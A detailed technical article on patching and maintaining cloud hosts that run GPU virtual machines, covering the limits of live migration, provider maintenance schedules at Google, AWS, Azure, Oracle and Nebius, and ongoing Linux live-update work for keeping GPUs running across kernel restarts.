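The time this takes depends mainly on how much GPU memory is in use and where the data is copied. A full-speed PCIe 5.0 connection can copy 80 GB from a GPU to the host's memory in less than two seconds. Writing the same data to a disk at 2 GB per second takes another 40 seconds. Tools that send the data directly to the new machine, such as Huang and colleagues' system, avoid the disk write.

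These tools run alongside the program, so they mainly suit customers, or a provider that runs the customer's program itself, as Microsoft does with Singularity. Most training programs already save their own checkpoints, which usually don't require an identical GPU.

Network connections are a common problem for these tools. DMTCP, a checkpointing tool for scientific computing, needs a separate plugin for each kind of network, according to Attar-Khorasani and colleagues. An extension called MANA avoids this by saving everything in the program except the communication library, then starting a fresh copy of the library and reconnecting. This works only if all the programs in the job stop and reconnect together.

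### RDMA connections

The guests in a training cluster usually communicate by *RDMA* (remote direct memory access), in which a network card in one host reads or writes memory in another without involving either operating system. RDMA is fast, but it causes the same kind of problem as GPU passthrough. Bierbaum, Antony and colleagues (2020) explain that the operating system loses the control over active connections that it would need for live migration.

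The network card stores part of each connection's state, including which messages it has sent and which the other side has acknowledged. The other side also needs the connection's number and the keys that give it access to the guest's memory, and a new card would normally assign different ones. A migration therefore has to recreate the same numbers and keys on the new card or send the new ones to every guest at the other end.

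The connection also has to survive the pause. When a guest stops, its peers' messages go unanswered, and their cards resend them a limited number of times before reporting an error. The cards wait 4.096 microseconds × 2^n before each retry, where n is a setting. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, sets n to 20 by default in recent versions and allows seven retries. Each wait is then about 4.3 seconds, so the connection should survive a pause of about half a minute. That is long enough to copy the state of eight A100s, which would take 12.8 seconds, but not that of eight B300s, which would take 46 seconds, unless the customer raises the limit.

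Li, Shu and colleagues tried to solve the connection problem in software in *Software-based Live Migration for Containerized RDMA* (2024). Their system, MigrRDMA, moves containers, which are isolated groups of programs that share the host's kernel. It adds a layer to the RDMA library inside each application. The layer gives the application its own fixed numbers and keys and translates them into the card's real ones, so the application can keep using the same ones when the real ones change. According to *SHIFT* (2025), a paper on surviving network-card failures, MigrRDMA sets up the new connections in advance and waits for messages in transit to arrive before it stops the container.

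In tests with connections running at full speed, this added 0.7 to 12.1 milliseconds of downtime. A longer version, *Software-based Live Migration for RDMA*, appeared at the networking conference SIGCOMM in 2025. In that version, moving a container during a Hadoop data-processing job delayed the job's completion by three seconds.

These results come from tests that moved containers, not VMs with GPUs, and the provider would again need access to software inside the guest. The layer also adds 3–9% overhead to sending and receiving data, even when nothing migrates. If this slowed a training job by 1%, the job would lose nearly 22 hours over 90 days, the usual minimum between Google's planned interruptions. A short stop every 90 days would probably waste less time.

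The other approach is to have the card save and restore its own connections. This needs no extra layer in the customer's software, since the card can keep the same connection numbers and keys after the move. NVIDIA's cards have supported moving live RDMA connections in QEMU VMs "for some time", according to *Checkpoint/Restore for RDMA* (Norwitz, 2026), a conference talk by an NVIDIA engineer. MigrRDMA (2025) reported no sign of such support in cards on the market, but that is out of date for NVIDIA's cards. *Device-Assisted Live Migration of RDMA Devices* (Polyakov, Shalom and colleagues, 2025), which an NVIDIA team presented at SOSP, a leading operating systems conference, also covers this approach.

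RDMA alone no longer rules out live migration. A provider whose network cards support migration could move a guest's network connections, but it would still need a way to move the GPUs.

### Why moving one member stalls the whole job

Even a perfect migration would interrupt the other guests in a training job. In a typical training step, each GPU works on its own share of the data, and then all the GPUs combine their results before any can start the next step. If one guest pauses for ten seconds, every other guest waits for about ten seconds too.

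Suppose a job uses 1,024 GPUs on 128 hosts, and the provider wants to patch all of them. If each guest pauses for 12.8 seconds and the provider moves one at a time, the job loses 27 minutes. Moving 16 guests at once cuts the loss to under two minutes, but the provider then needs 16 spare hosts with 128 GPUs between them. Copying also uses network capacity that the job needs, so training may slow down before each pause.

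A provider could instead stop the whole job once, patch all the hosts at the same time and restart from a checkpoint. Google recommends this for its H4D machines, which are designed for scientific computing and have RDMA but no GPUs. It does not live-migrate them because it believes live migration would "severely impact application performance".

I expect this to be right for many large training jobs too, at least if they save checkpoints often and the provider has few spare hosts. The argument is much weaker for a job that runs on one host, such as serving a model that fits on eight GPUs. No other guest has to wait for it, and its users may notice a restart much more than a short pause.

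The summary of Google's KVM Forum 2025 talk, *Preserving VFIO PCI Devices During Kernel Live Updates*, says that live migration isn't feasible for VMs that rely on GPUs, or for training clusters spread over many hosts, where it is "complex and disruptive". Google is therefore developing a way to keep the devices running while it replaces the kernel on the same host.

### NVLink between hosts

Some newer systems connect hosts even more closely. In NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, 72 GPUs on 18 hosts share one fast NVLink network, called an *NVLink domain*, and can read and write each other's memory directly. A guest that moved to another rack would lose this connection, so the provider would have to keep a spare host in every rack.

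The other GPUs would also have to switch from the old GPU's memory to the new one's at the right moment. The quiet period in VFIO does not solve this problem because it coordinates only the devices of a single guest, and the GPUs in an NVLink domain may belong to guests on many hosts, each with its own copy of QEMU. Moving a guest within the rack also will not help if the provider needs to work on the NVLink switches.

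Moving the whole job may be easier. Norwitz describes how CRIU can save programs with active RDMA connections and restore them on NVIDIA's network cards. If all the programs are saved together, none of them has to reconnect. Norwitz adds that large training and inference jobs typically run on bare metal, where VM live migration is not an option. The provider still needs enough free GPUs for the whole job, unless it is willing to keep the job stopped until the original hosts are ready again.

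### Confidential VMs

Confidential computing protects a guest from the provider. The processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the host's software cannot obtain. Ordinary live migration depends on the hypervisor reading this memory. If the hypervisor copied the encrypted data unchanged, the processor on the new host could not decrypt it, so trusted components on the two hosts first have to verify each other and agree on a key for the transfer.

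Google supports live migration for confidential VMs only on its N2D and C3D machine types, and only when they use AMD's SEV technology. Most of its confidential VMs therefore have to stop for host maintenance.

Microsoft has introduced live migration for confidential VMs on Azure, which often had to restart for critical patches. According to Petri's *Confidential Live Migration Enables Secure Azure VM Transfers without Reboots*, Azure first checks that the VM can move and that the new host meets its security requirements. It then sets up an encrypted channel between the two hosts and copies the VM across in rounds, as in an ordinary live migration. The switch goes only one way, which should prevent anyone from running a second copy of the VM on the old host.

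Petri does not mention GPUs, which would make migrating a confidential VM considerably harder. An NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode blocks the host from reading its memory, and the guest's driver uses keys agreed with that particular GPU to encrypt the data it sends. To migrate such a guest, the provider would need a GPU that can export its state in encrypted form. The guest would also have to verify the new GPU and agree on new keys with it before sending it any data.

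## What providers do to GPU machines during maintenance

When a fix requires restarting the host and the provider cannot move a GPU guest elsewhere, the provider has to stop or reboot the guest. Google, AWS and Azure all do this, but they differ in how much warning they give and how much control customers have over the timing. On Google's large GPU machines, customers normally learn the date about 90 days ahead and can make it earlier but not later. On AWS and Azure, customers can often postpone a reboot for a few weeks. All three companies may act sooner in an emergency.

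| Machines | What the provider does | How often | Notice | Customer's control over the date | Data on local disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, GPU machines in general | Stops them, and restarts them if the customer has chosen this | About every two weeks | 1 hour | Can start early on some series | Lost |
| Google A3 Edge | Stops and restarts them | Typically 30 days apart or more | 7 days | Can start early | Lost |
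| Google A3 High (8 GPUs), A3 Mega, A3 Ultra, A4, A4X, A4X Max | Stops them | Typically 90 days apart or more | 90 days | Can start early | Kept |
| AWS, all machines | Reboots them on the same host or another one, or stops them | Infrequently | By email, in advance | Can often postpone until a deadline | Kept in a reboot, lost in a stop |
| Azure, GPU machines (N series) | Reboots them | Rarely | Typically 35 days | Can pick a time within the notice period, unless the work is urgent | May be lost |

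### Google's two schedules

Google generally requires customers to set any machine with a GPU to stop for host maintenance. According to Google Cloud, this maintenance typically happens once every two weeks and occasionally more often. The large machines in the table's third row follow a different schedule, which works out to about four planned stops a year instead of 26.

Google Cloud gives a final warning 60 minutes before maintenance for most GPUs, but only 10 minutes before for the A4X, A4 and A3 Ultra, which are among its most expensive machines. The warning appears in a metadata value that programs on the machine can watch. A separate field shows the planned date up to 90 days ahead, so customers with these newer machines can plan well in advance, even though their software has only 10 minutes to save its work after the final warning.

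On most older GPU machines, a stop also erases the Local SSDs, which are disks inside the host. Google advises customers to copy needed data to network storage first. On the machines with the 90-day schedule, Google keeps the Local SSD data through the stop, so a training job does not have to download its dataset again.

Google's maintenance notices include a field with a misleading name, "canReschedule". According to Google Cloud's *Monitor and plan for a host maintenance event*, the field shows whether the customer can start the maintenance during the notice period. Google Cloud's *Supported services* lists virtual machines as allowing updates on demand but not rescheduling.

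The intervals are approximate and not guaranteed, and Google has exceeded its usual rate before. In *Elevated frequency of Host Maintenance events on GCE instances* (2020), Google Cloud told customers that machines with both GPUs and SSDs had been stopping unusually often since August 2020. Google was preparing a firmware update to fix the problem and advised customers to switch to V100 GPUs, which were unaffected, in the meantime.

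Some updates don't require stopping the machine. Google applies some small hypervisor and network upgrades in the background on its H4D machines, which cannot live-migrate either, according to Google Cloud's *Manage host events across H4D VMs*.

### One date for a whole cluster

Maintenance interrupts a large training job much more often if its hosts stop on different dates. If a job needs 128 hosts and each stops once every 90 days at a different time, maintenance interrupts the job about 1.4 times a day, compared with once every 90 days if all the hosts stop together.

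Customers who reserve capacity on Google's large GPU machines can choose between grouped and independent maintenance. Google Cloud's *Review compute instance and cluster configurations* recommends grouped maintenance for training and independent maintenance for inference or small training jobs. An inference service usually runs several copies of its model, so it can keep answering users while one is down.

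Google divides a reservation into blocks and sub-blocks of neighbouring hosts. According to Google Cloud's *Manage host events across reservations*, a customer can start maintenance early on all or part of a reservation, and can limit it to hosts in use or to unused hosts. A customer with spare hosts could update those first, restart the job on them from a checkpoint, and then update the rest.

The customer also chooses who deals with broken hosts, though neither of the two modes moves a running guest. In "managed" mode, Google restarts the guest on another host in the same reservation if one is free. In "all capacity" mode, the customer handles the recovery and can use capacity outside the reservation.

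Google's TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself, cannot live-migrate either. In all capacity mode, TPU maintenance is always grouped. Google promises about 90 days' notice and at most one round every 90 days, according to Google Cloud's *Manage maintenance events with TPUs in All Capacity mode*. If the customer has not started the work by the end of the notice period, Google does it "without exception". If Google schedules a second round before the first has run, the second takes place on day 180. A routine update that just misses the first round could therefore wait almost six months, unless the customer starts it early.

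Some TPU hosts run two VMs, and starting maintenance on one VM triggers it for both. Google Cloud's *Manage maintenance events for TPUs in managed capacity mode* recommends that customers using this mode save a checkpoint about once an hour. TPU jobs often recover from maintenance automatically, but sometimes the customer has to delete the TPU VMs, create new ones and restart the job.

### A Google GPU machine from notice to restart

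Google Cloud includes a sample notice for "vm-01", an A3 Ultra machine with eight GPUs. Its maintenance window runs from 19:00 to 22:00 UTC on November 1, 2024. With the standard notice, the maintenance would go as follows:

1. Around August 3, Google adds an entry to the customer's log, announcing that it has scheduled maintenance. The machine's metadata shows the window, the status "pending" and the reasons, which in this case are a planned infrastructure update and a planned network update. The latest possible start is also 19:00 on November 1, so the customer cannot delay it.
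2. Until then, the customer can start the maintenance at any time, for example between two training runs. This takes one command or a click in Google's web console.
3. If the customer does nothing, the window opens on November 1 and the status changes to "ongoing". Ten minutes before the stop, the metadata value for the final warning changes from "NONE" to "TERMINATE_ON_HOST_MAINTENANCE". A program that watches this value can tell the training job to save a checkpoint.
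4. Google stops the guest and records this in the log. Everything in the guest's memory and the GPUs' memory disappears, but the data on the Local SSDs remains. Google then updates the host.
5. When the work is finished, Google logs its completion and removes the notice. The guest boots again if the customer has turned on automatic restart.

After the guest boots, the customer's job scheduler or a startup script has to relaunch the training program and load the last checkpoint. Customers can test this process with Google's simulated maintenance on the A3 High and A3 Mega, but not on the A3 Ultra or newer machine types.

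Customers get much less notice when hardware is failing. If a GPU overheats or an NVLink connection develops a fault, Google by default gives a few hours' warning before it takes the host away for repair. Customers with reserved hosts can extend this to at least seven days, but their jobs may then run on faulty hardware for longer.

### AWS: reboots, moves and stops

AWS has general rules for maintenance and publishes no separate rule for GPU machines. AWS's *Scheduled events for Amazon EC2 instances* describes three main types of event:

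- In an **in-place reboot**, the guest reboots and stays on the same host, which AWS works on in the meantime.
- In a **reboot migration**, the guest shuts down and boots on a different host.
- In a **stop**, AWS shuts the guest down and leaves it off. When the customer starts it again, it boots on a different host.

According to AWS's *Manage Amazon EC2 instances scheduled for reboot*, an in-place reboot typically takes seconds and a reboot migration takes minutes. AWS lists BIOS updates as one reason for scheduled events. A large GPU server can hardly restart its firmware in a few seconds, so a BIOS update probably requires a reboot migration or a stop. AWS preserves the data on local disks in both kinds of scheduled reboot, even when the guest changes hosts, but a stop erases it.

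One way customers can influence the date is by setting weekly event windows, which AWS introduced in 2021 (*Amazon EC2 now supports custom time windows for Scheduled Events*). AWS then schedules instance reboots and stops within those windows. Each time range must last at least two hours, and the ranges must total at least four hours a week, according to AWS's *Create custom event windows for scheduled events*. Changing a window does not move an event that AWS has already scheduled.

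AWS customers can also postpone some events, but only those with a deadline and only up to that deadline, according to *Reschedule a scheduled event for an EC2 instance*. In AWS's sample event, the reboot is due on March 14 and the deadline is April 5, which leaves 22 days. According to an accepted answer in *What is a typical lead time for EC2 scheduled event?*, a thread on AWS's question forum, customers get 14 days' notice and another 14 days for rescheduling, with less for critical events. That answer is several years old and is not a formal policy. AWS says customers typically cannot reschedule if the host's hardware is failing.

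A customer can also stop a guest and start it again before the event, which moves it to another host and clears the event. In May 2025, AWS made this easier for scheduled reboot migrations (*Announcing customer-initiated reboot migrations for EC2 Scheduled Events*, 2025). If the customer reboots the guest after receiving the notice, AWS now tries to move it to a new host during that reboot. If the move fails, the guest reboots on its current host and the event stays scheduled.

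This change probably does little for AI customers, because AWS does not support it for machines that have local disks, use its Elastic Fabric Adapter (a network card for clusters) or run on bare metal. AWS's large GPU machines, such as the P5, have local disks, and training clusters normally use the adapter. Customers can still stop and start a guest by hand, but this erases the local disks and requires a free machine of the same type, which may be hard to find without a reservation.

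### Azure: GPU exclusions and the 35-day window

Azure prefers maintenance methods that don't reboot the guest. The two main ones are live migration and memory-preserving maintenance (the pause-and-update method described earlier), and more than 90% of Azure's VMs can use them. Microsoft excludes the whole N series, its GPU line, from both methods, along with the G, L and H series.

Microsoft also lists both features as "Not Supported" for Azure's recent AI machines, which have H100, H200, GB200 and GB300 GPUs. Azure can still apply updates that don't affect guests, which Microsoft says are most of its updates.

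When maintenance requires a reboot, Azure gives the customer a self-service period, typically 35 days. (Elsewhere in the same documentation, Microsoft states the period as four weeks.) During this time, the customer can have Azure restart the VM on a host that already has the update. The VM loses its temporary disk and may get a new public IP address. Once the period ends, Azure carries out the remaining maintenance on its own schedule.

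Azure carries out these reboots one availability zone (a separate group of data centres) at a time. Within an availability set (a group of VMs that the customer wants to keep from failing together), it reboots one of up to 20 subgroups at a time. This protects a website with several servers, but it could interrupt a training job several times if the job spans several subgroups. The job's owner would do better to restart all its VMs together during the self-service period.

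Microsoft Azure customers who have a physical server to themselves, either as a dedicated host or as an "isolated" VM, can delay updates with a feature called maintenance control. Azure holds back every update that would affect the guest, including those that only pause it briefly, for up to 35 days. The customer can apply all the pending updates at any time in that period. If the customer doesn't, Azure applies them at the end. A new 35-day period begins when the next update becomes available.

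Azure's large GPU machines are probably isolated VMs. Microsoft's *Virtual machine isolation in Azure* defines an isolated VM as the only one on its server. Azure marks isolated sizes with an "i" in their names, and the name of its H100 machine, Standard_ND96isr_H100_v5, includes one. Customers would need to confirm with Microsoft that a machine is isolated before relying on it.

### When the provider won't wait

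A serious security flaw can override most of these arrangements. Google labels critical or urgent updates "unscheduled" and promises only as much notice as it can give, which is usually much less than for planned work. The option of seven days' emergency notice covers faulty hardware, not security patches. On AWS, event windows do not apply to "expedited" events.

Azure's position is less clear. When Microsoft introduced maintenance control, it said that it might override a customer's schedule as a last resort to fix a high-severity security issue. Its documentation for Azure's China service adds that it does this only when the update has no effect on customer resources. Taken literally, an urgent fix that requires a reboot would have to wait until the customer applies it or the 35 days run out. The original announcement, which covered all of Azure's public regions, has no such restriction.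 Microsoft seems unlikely to leave a critical vulnerability open for a month to honour a maintenance schedule.

The published rules generally allow a provider to patch a GPU host quickly if it is willing to interrupt the customer. They mainly protect customers from interruptions for routine maintenance.

### Oracle and Nebius

Oracle gives customers the most control, at least over firmware upgrades on linked GPU hosts, which have to wait until the customer shuts down the clusters there. For VMs in general, Oracle's *Choose whether VM instances are automatically restarted after physical host maintenance* (2020) describes an option to keep a VM off after maintenance instead of restarting it automatically. This could suit a training cluster, where one VM can't start work until the others are ready.

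Nebius, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs, has given much shorter notice. At 18:48 on Saturday, December 20, its *Planned Maintenance* (2025) announced a GPU firmware upgrade for a whole cluster in the UK. Nebius asked customers to stop their GPU machines by 10:00 on Monday, about 39 hours later, and said it would stop any that were still running. The upgrade fixed problems that could disrupt long training jobs. Nebius reported that the upgrade took almost 24 hours.

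In March 2026, Nebius stopped every customer VM on a cluster of H200 machines for urgent work on the power supply. Nebius' *Urgent Maintenance* (2026) predicted 15 hours of downtime, but the company didn't report all the machines back until nearly 19 hours had passed. Even if the GPUs had supported live migration, it would have been of limited use because Nebius would have needed a second cluster to receive the VMs.

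When a single machine has a problem, Nebius gives the customer a code that shows whether the fault is in a GPU, the InfiniBand network or the rest of the server, and asks the customer to stop and start the VM. The customer can lose the GPUs by doing this. According to Nebius' *Capacity reservations for Compute virtual machines*, a stopped VM's GPUs go back into a shared pool unless the customer has reserved them, so another customer may have taken them by the time the maintenance is over.

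### Who patches a bare metal machine

On a bare metal machine, the customer's own operating system runs directly on the hardware, so the customer has to patch some layers that the provider would otherwise look after. The usual division is roughly this, though contracts vary:

| Layer | Who patches it on a VM | Who patches it on bare metal |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's programs and GPU driver | Customer | Customer |
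| Kernel running directly on the server | Provider | Customer |
| Hypervisor | Provider | Nobody, unless the customer installs one |
| Software that manages the links between GPUs | Usually the provider | Often the customer |
| CPU microcode | Provider | Provider through the BIOS, or customer through the kernel |
| BIOS, management controller and other firmware | Provider | Usually the provider |

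The customer knows when a training run will end, so it can reboot the servers for a kernel update then, or apply a live patch sooner. But the provider normally has no access to the customer's operating system, so it cannot install a kernel fix if the customer doesn't.

Bare metal machines still need maintenance from the provider, which has to update the firmware, repair the hardware and maintain the network. Google stops its bare metal A4X Max on the same schedule as the A4X, which runs VMs.

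Some customers install their own hypervisor on bare metal and rent out VMs. They have to patch the software that isolates their users from one another, and they have the same trouble as any other provider moving VMs with passed-through GPUs.

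## Updating the host beneath a running GPU machine

A provider that cannot move a GPU guest can try to update the host's software with the guest in place. Live patches already do this for small kernel fixes on GPU hosts. Replacing the whole kernel is harder because a normal restart resets the GPUs. Linux developers are working on a way to keep the GPUs running during a restart, but in July 2026 their public code still reset them.

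### Live patching

Because a live patch changes the kernel while it runs, the guests don't pause and the GPUs keep working.

The easiest fix to deliver this way is adding a missing check. Suppose a function copies data from a guest without checking its length. The corrected function takes the same inputs and returns the same outputs, so some threads can finish running the old version while others start the new one.

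Mixing old and new versions of functions causes problems when a patch changes how two functions work together. Suppose the first function used to release a lock before it returned, and the patch moves the release to the second. A thread that ran the old version of the first and the new version of the second would release the lock twice. Linux therefore switches a thread to the new versions only when the thread is not in the middle of any function that the patch replaces. A thread that sleeps inside one of those functions can delay the patch for a long time.

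Changes to data structures are even harder to live-patch. If a fix adds a field to a structure, the copies already in memory don't have that field. Linux lets the patch's author store the extra data separately, but someone has to write and test the code to do this for each fix. Microsoft Azure has live-patched its hosts since 2017, but found that some large updates contained changes it could not live-patch.

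A kernel live patch also does not fix QEMU, the hypervisor program. Oracle has developed a way to replace QEMU on the same host that pauses the guest only briefly and preserves its outside connections. The first version came out in QEMU 8.2, and Oracle planned a second for QEMU 10.0. The host's kernel keeps running throughout, so in principle it can keep a passed-through GPU in place while a new QEMU process replaces the old one.

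### Pausing the guests while the host restarts

For updates too large for a live patch, Azure pauses the guests and keeps their memory in place while it updates the host. It calls this method memory-preserving maintenance. Some variants restart only one component of the host, which shortens the pause. Azure does not offer the method for its GPU machines, and its engineers attribute the gaps in coverage to "a variety of technical reasons".

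The likely reasons follow from how passthrough works. Pausing a guest stops its virtual processors but not its GPU, which keeps working through its queue and may still be writing to the guest's memory. If the host then restarts normally, the old kernel shuts the GPU down and its state is lost. If the old kernel left the GPU running, the GPU's reads and writes would fail when the new kernel set up the IOMMU from scratch. Without an IOMMU, the GPU might overwrite memory that the new kernel had started using.

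The guest's driver could put the GPU to sleep before the restart, as happens when someone closes a laptop, but the provider would need the customer's cooperation.

### How Linux live update works

Google is developing a version of pause-and-resume that keeps the GPU running. It said in its September 2025 KVM Forum talk that it is doing this because live migration is not feasible for GPU guests or large training clusters. That claim is too strong for vGPU guests, but it holds for Google's own machines.

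The method builds on *kexec*, a Linux feature that starts a new kernel directly from the old one and skips the slow firmware startup. Kexec alone resets the devices and does not preserve the contents of memory. *Live Update Orchestrator* (Tatashin, 2025) describes what Google and others have added to it. Linux 6.16 added *Kexec Handover* (KHO), which lets the old kernel mark areas of memory that the new kernel must leave alone and pass on a description of their contents. Linux 6.19 added the *Live Update Orchestrator* (LUO), which manages the whole update and tracks what belongs to each guest.

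With KHO, the new kernel needs some memory before it has read the list of areas to avoid. The old kernel therefore sets aside an area that never holds preserved data, and the new kernel uses only that area at first. This could fail on hosts that reserved half or more of their memory as "gigantic" pages, typically 1 GB each, and hypervisors often use large pages for guests. Linux developers fixed the problem in August 2026, during development of version 7.3.

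LUO works with *file descriptors*, the handles through which a Linux program uses an open file or device. QEMU can hold a guest's memory and its passed-through GPU through such handles. Normally they disappear when the program exits. LUO keeps them, so that a new copy of the program can collect them after the restart:

1. **Preparation.** While the guest is still running, a management program on the host loads the new kernel into memory and opens a LUO session. The hypervisor program adds the handles for the guest's memory and devices to the session, and the kernel saves what it will need to rebuild each one.
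2. **Pause.** The hypervisor program stops the guest's virtual processors, saves their state and exits. The management program keeps the session open and triggers the restart.
3. **Jump.** The old kernel makes a last check of everything in the session, shuts down and starts the new kernel.
4. **Reconnection.** The management program restores the session and gives it to a new copy of the hypervisor program, which collects the handles and resumes the guest.
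5. **Clean-up.** With the guest running again, the hypervisor program closes the session and takes back full ownership of the memory and devices.

If the management program crashes before the jump, the kernel discards the session and the guest keeps its resources. If the jump fails to start, the old kernel can undo its last preparations.

The blackout lasts from step 2 to step 4. The guest's memory and the GPUs' memory stay where they are, which avoids a copy that would take 46 seconds over one fast link for eight 288 GB GPUs. The length of the blackout depends mostly on how fast the host can shut down and boot. *Supporting Live Update in VFIO* (Matlack, Hilke and Sharma, 2025) gives it only as "Xs".

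Engineers are still finding ways to shorten the update. In *Blackout Reduction* (Tatashin, 2025), shutting down devices takes by far the largest part of the shutdown time. Google's team also found and removed a line of code that waited for one second. Other ideas include loading the kernel uncompressed and deferring some memory setup until after the boot. Deferring memory setup did not work with KHO in December 2025, but Rapoport (2026), in *[GIT PULL] liveupdate*, submitted a fix for Linux 7.2.

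The biggest advantage of live update for a training cluster may be that it needs no spare hosts. In the earlier example of a job on 128 hosts, the job lost 27 minutes when the provider migrated the guests one at a time. With live update, the provider could restart all 128 kernels at once, and the job would lose roughly the time of the slowest restart. The provider would want to test the new kernel on a few hosts first, because a fault in it could stop the whole job.

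RDMA connections may also survive more easily than in a migration. If the network cards keep running, they can still acknowledge many of the messages that arrive during the pause, so the other guests' cards are less likely to time out.

### Keeping the GPU running

Passthrough makes migration hard, but it helps with live update. The GPU's driver runs inside the guest, so its records are in the guest's memory, which KHO preserves anyway. The host only has to avoid disturbing the GPU and keep the path between the GPU and the guest's memory open, without reading or interpreting the GPU's internal state.

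Part of that path is the GPU's PCI address. Every DMA request carries an ID made up of the device's bus, device and function numbers, and the IOMMU uses this ID to find the right page tables. The device and function numbers stay the same, but Linux can assign new bus numbers when it boots. If the GPU's bus number changed, the IOMMU would not find the right page tables and the transfers would fail. The patches in Matlack (2026), *[PATCH v8 00/12] PCI* make the new kernel keep the old bus numbers.

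They also preserve the PCI bridges between the device and the processor, and the settings that control how requests travel through them. And they stop the old kernel from disabling *bus mastering* (a device's permission to start its own transfers) at shutdown, as it normally would.

The IOMMU's tables must also survive the update. Khawaja (2025), in *[RFC PATCH v2 00/32] Add live update state preservation*, proposes patches that preserve both the page tables and the entries that link each device to them. The new kernel restores these as it boots and reconnects the devices to them. The new hypervisor program could later build new tables and switch the GPU to them, but the code did not yet include this switch. At the time, the code worked only with Intel's IOMMU, with AMD and Arm support to follow. NVIDIA's GB200 systems have Arm processors, so they would have to wait for Arm support.

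Another problem is that no kernel is ready to receive interrupts during the jump. A GPU raises an interrupt to signal to the guest that it has finished some work. Matlack, Hilke and Sharma propose that the hypervisor program turn off the device's interrupts before the jump and afterwards send the guest every interrupt the device might have raised, in case one was missed. The guest's driver would then check for finished work and often find none.

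That should usually be harmless, but Rientjes (2025), in *[Hypervisor Live Update] Notes from September 22, 2025*, reports that developers had heard about side effects in Windows guests. These may matter less for AI guests, most of which run Linux. Some processors can instead record the interrupts in memory until the guest resumes.

The new kernel also has to leave the GPU alone while booting. Linux normally looks for a driver for each device it finds, and a driver built into the kernel could claim the GPU before VFIO does and start resetting it. In December 2025, the developers had several ideas for preventing this but had not settled on one.

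Finally, the old kernel has to hand over its data in a format the new kernel can read. If the new kernel cannot read the PCI data, Matlack's patches make it crash on purpose, because continuing could corrupt memory. The customer would then lose the guest with no warning, which is worse than a planned stop. Providers would have to test each pair of kernel versions before using them. An urgent security fix usually changes little else, so it is less likely to cause a mismatch than a major upgrade.

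### Network cards and direct transfers between devices

Live update is harder for devices whose drivers run on the host. When several guests share a network card through SR-IOV, a driver on the host still manages the card as a whole. If the host's kernel restarts, the new driver has to recover all of the old driver's state.

In *Supporting Hypervisor Kexec with Modern Devices*, Jayachandran and Mahameed explain why it is difficult to update the host beneath a running machine that uses NVIDIA's cards. The driver keeps the state of the whole device in memory, and more than one driver may use the same card. RDMA programs also set up connections and memory permissions with little involvement from the kernel, and one user can have millions of these objects. Saving and restoring them would require changes at several layers of software, which Jayachandran and Mahameed call too complex for some devices.

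One proposal is to move the card's main driver out of the kernel into an ordinary program, whose memory KHO can preserve like a guest's. The software that manages the provider's network would move into a VM. To update that software, the provider would start a second VM with the new version and switch the traffic to it, without restarting the host. Tatashin similarly suggests removing most device drivers from the host, so that it manages only processors and memory. This would also shorten the blackout.

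In AI servers, a GPU and a network card often send data directly to each other over PCI, bypassing the host's memory. Matlack's patches do not yet support these transfers. To keep them going, the new kernel must leave the devices' memory at the same PCI addresses and preserve the bridge settings that route traffic there. The patches do not cover virtual functions either.

### What was ready in 2026

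By mid-2026, upstream Linux (the shared public version) could preserve a guest's memory but could not keep its GPU running. Sharma (2026), in *[PATCH v5 00/20] vfio/pci*, lists the five phases of the device work. The right-hand column shows what each would probably mean for a GPU guest.

| Phase | What survives the jump | What it means for a GPU guest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The handle to the device and its PCI address, but Linux resets the device | The job loses everything on the GPU |
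| 2 | The device, without a reset | The GPU's memory could survive, but its transfers might fail |
| 3 | The device, with DMA running and no IOMMU | The job could continue, but not safely on a cloud host |
| 4 | The device, with DMA running through the IOMMU | What a cloud needs for GPU passthrough |
| 5 | Virtual functions, with DMA running through the IOMMU | Guests could also keep their share of a network card |

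Sharma's patches of July 14, 2026, cover only phase 1. Just before the jump, they reset the device and turn off its bus mastering. An earlier draft, Sharma (2025), in *[RFC PATCH 00/21] VFIO live update support*, skipped the reset and aimed to keep DMA running. The next month, Matlack (2025), in *[PATCH 00/21] vfio/pci* preserved the handle without keeping the device fully running, so that work on the IOMMU and on device state could proceed in parallel.

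Phase 1 alone would do little for a training job. The guest's processors and memory would survive the update, but its GPU would lose all its state, so the customer would probably have to reload the driver and restart the job from a checkpoint.

All three sets of patches were still under review in late July, according to the developers' meeting notes in Duan (2026), *[Hypervisor Live Update] Notes from July 27, 2026*. Sharma was preparing a sixth version of the VFIO patches, and Khawaja a fourth version of the IOMMU patches. Matlack posted an eighth version of the PCI patches the next day and still needed the PCI maintainer's agreement on how to merge them. Matlack had tested the PCI patches on a server with eight of Intel's data-copying accelerators and one solid-state drive, but no GPU.

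The developers met again in Prague in October. In a talk summary for that meeting, *VFIO Live Update Road to Continuous DMA*, Sharma (2026) still described phase 1 as a recently posted set of patches and planned to discuss concerns about it. Summaries were due by early August, so this one may describe the situation at that time. Linux maintainers may have accepted phase 1 since then, but it resets the GPU.

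The Linux Plumbers Conference's *Live Update MC* (2026) called upstream support "still in its infancy". Its organisers had used the same words the year before, but support had progressed since then. By 2026, Linux included KHO, LUO and support for preserving ordinary guest memory. Version 261 of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, can also use LUO to preserve a service's data.

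Providers may have their own, more advanced versions of live update. According to Rientjes' notes, Google's internal approach to preserving VFIO devices would differ from the one it submits to Linux, so Google could already be using live update on some hosts. But under its public rules, GPU machines still stop for host maintenance, so customers should not count on it. Azure's hosts run Hyper-V, so patches to KVM would not benefit them directly. Rientjes (2026), in *[Hypervisor Live Update] Notes from February 23, 2026*, mentions separate work on keeping Hyper-V guests alive through a kernel update.

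### The Caretaker proposal

Even a complete live update would pause the guest while the new kernel boots. The GPU might finish the work in its queue in a fraction of a second and then sit idle. Tatashin (2026), in *[RFC] proposal* describes a way to keep the guest's virtual processors running too.

A guest runs most of its instructions directly on the processor. When it does something that needs the hypervisor, such as using an emulated device, the processor switches to the host, which is called a *VM exit*. If a VM exit happens while the host has no working kernel, nothing can handle it.

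Tatashin's solution is the *Caretaker*, a small program that sits between each virtual processor and the hypervisor. It normally passes most VM exits on to the hypervisor. Before the host jumps to the new kernel, the old kernel hands the guest's physical processors to the Caretaker and stops using them. The host restarts on a few other processors, and the new kernel skips the guest's processors when it boots.

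During this gap, the Caretaker handles simple exits by itself. If the guest is idle, the Caretaker halts the processor until the next interrupt. If the guest sets a timer or queries the processor's features, the Caretaker can respond using data that the old kernel prepared. More complicated exits have to wait until the new kernel takes over. A virtual processor that uses an emulated device, or touches memory that the hypervisor has not mapped yet, waits in a loop until then, while the other virtual processors continue.

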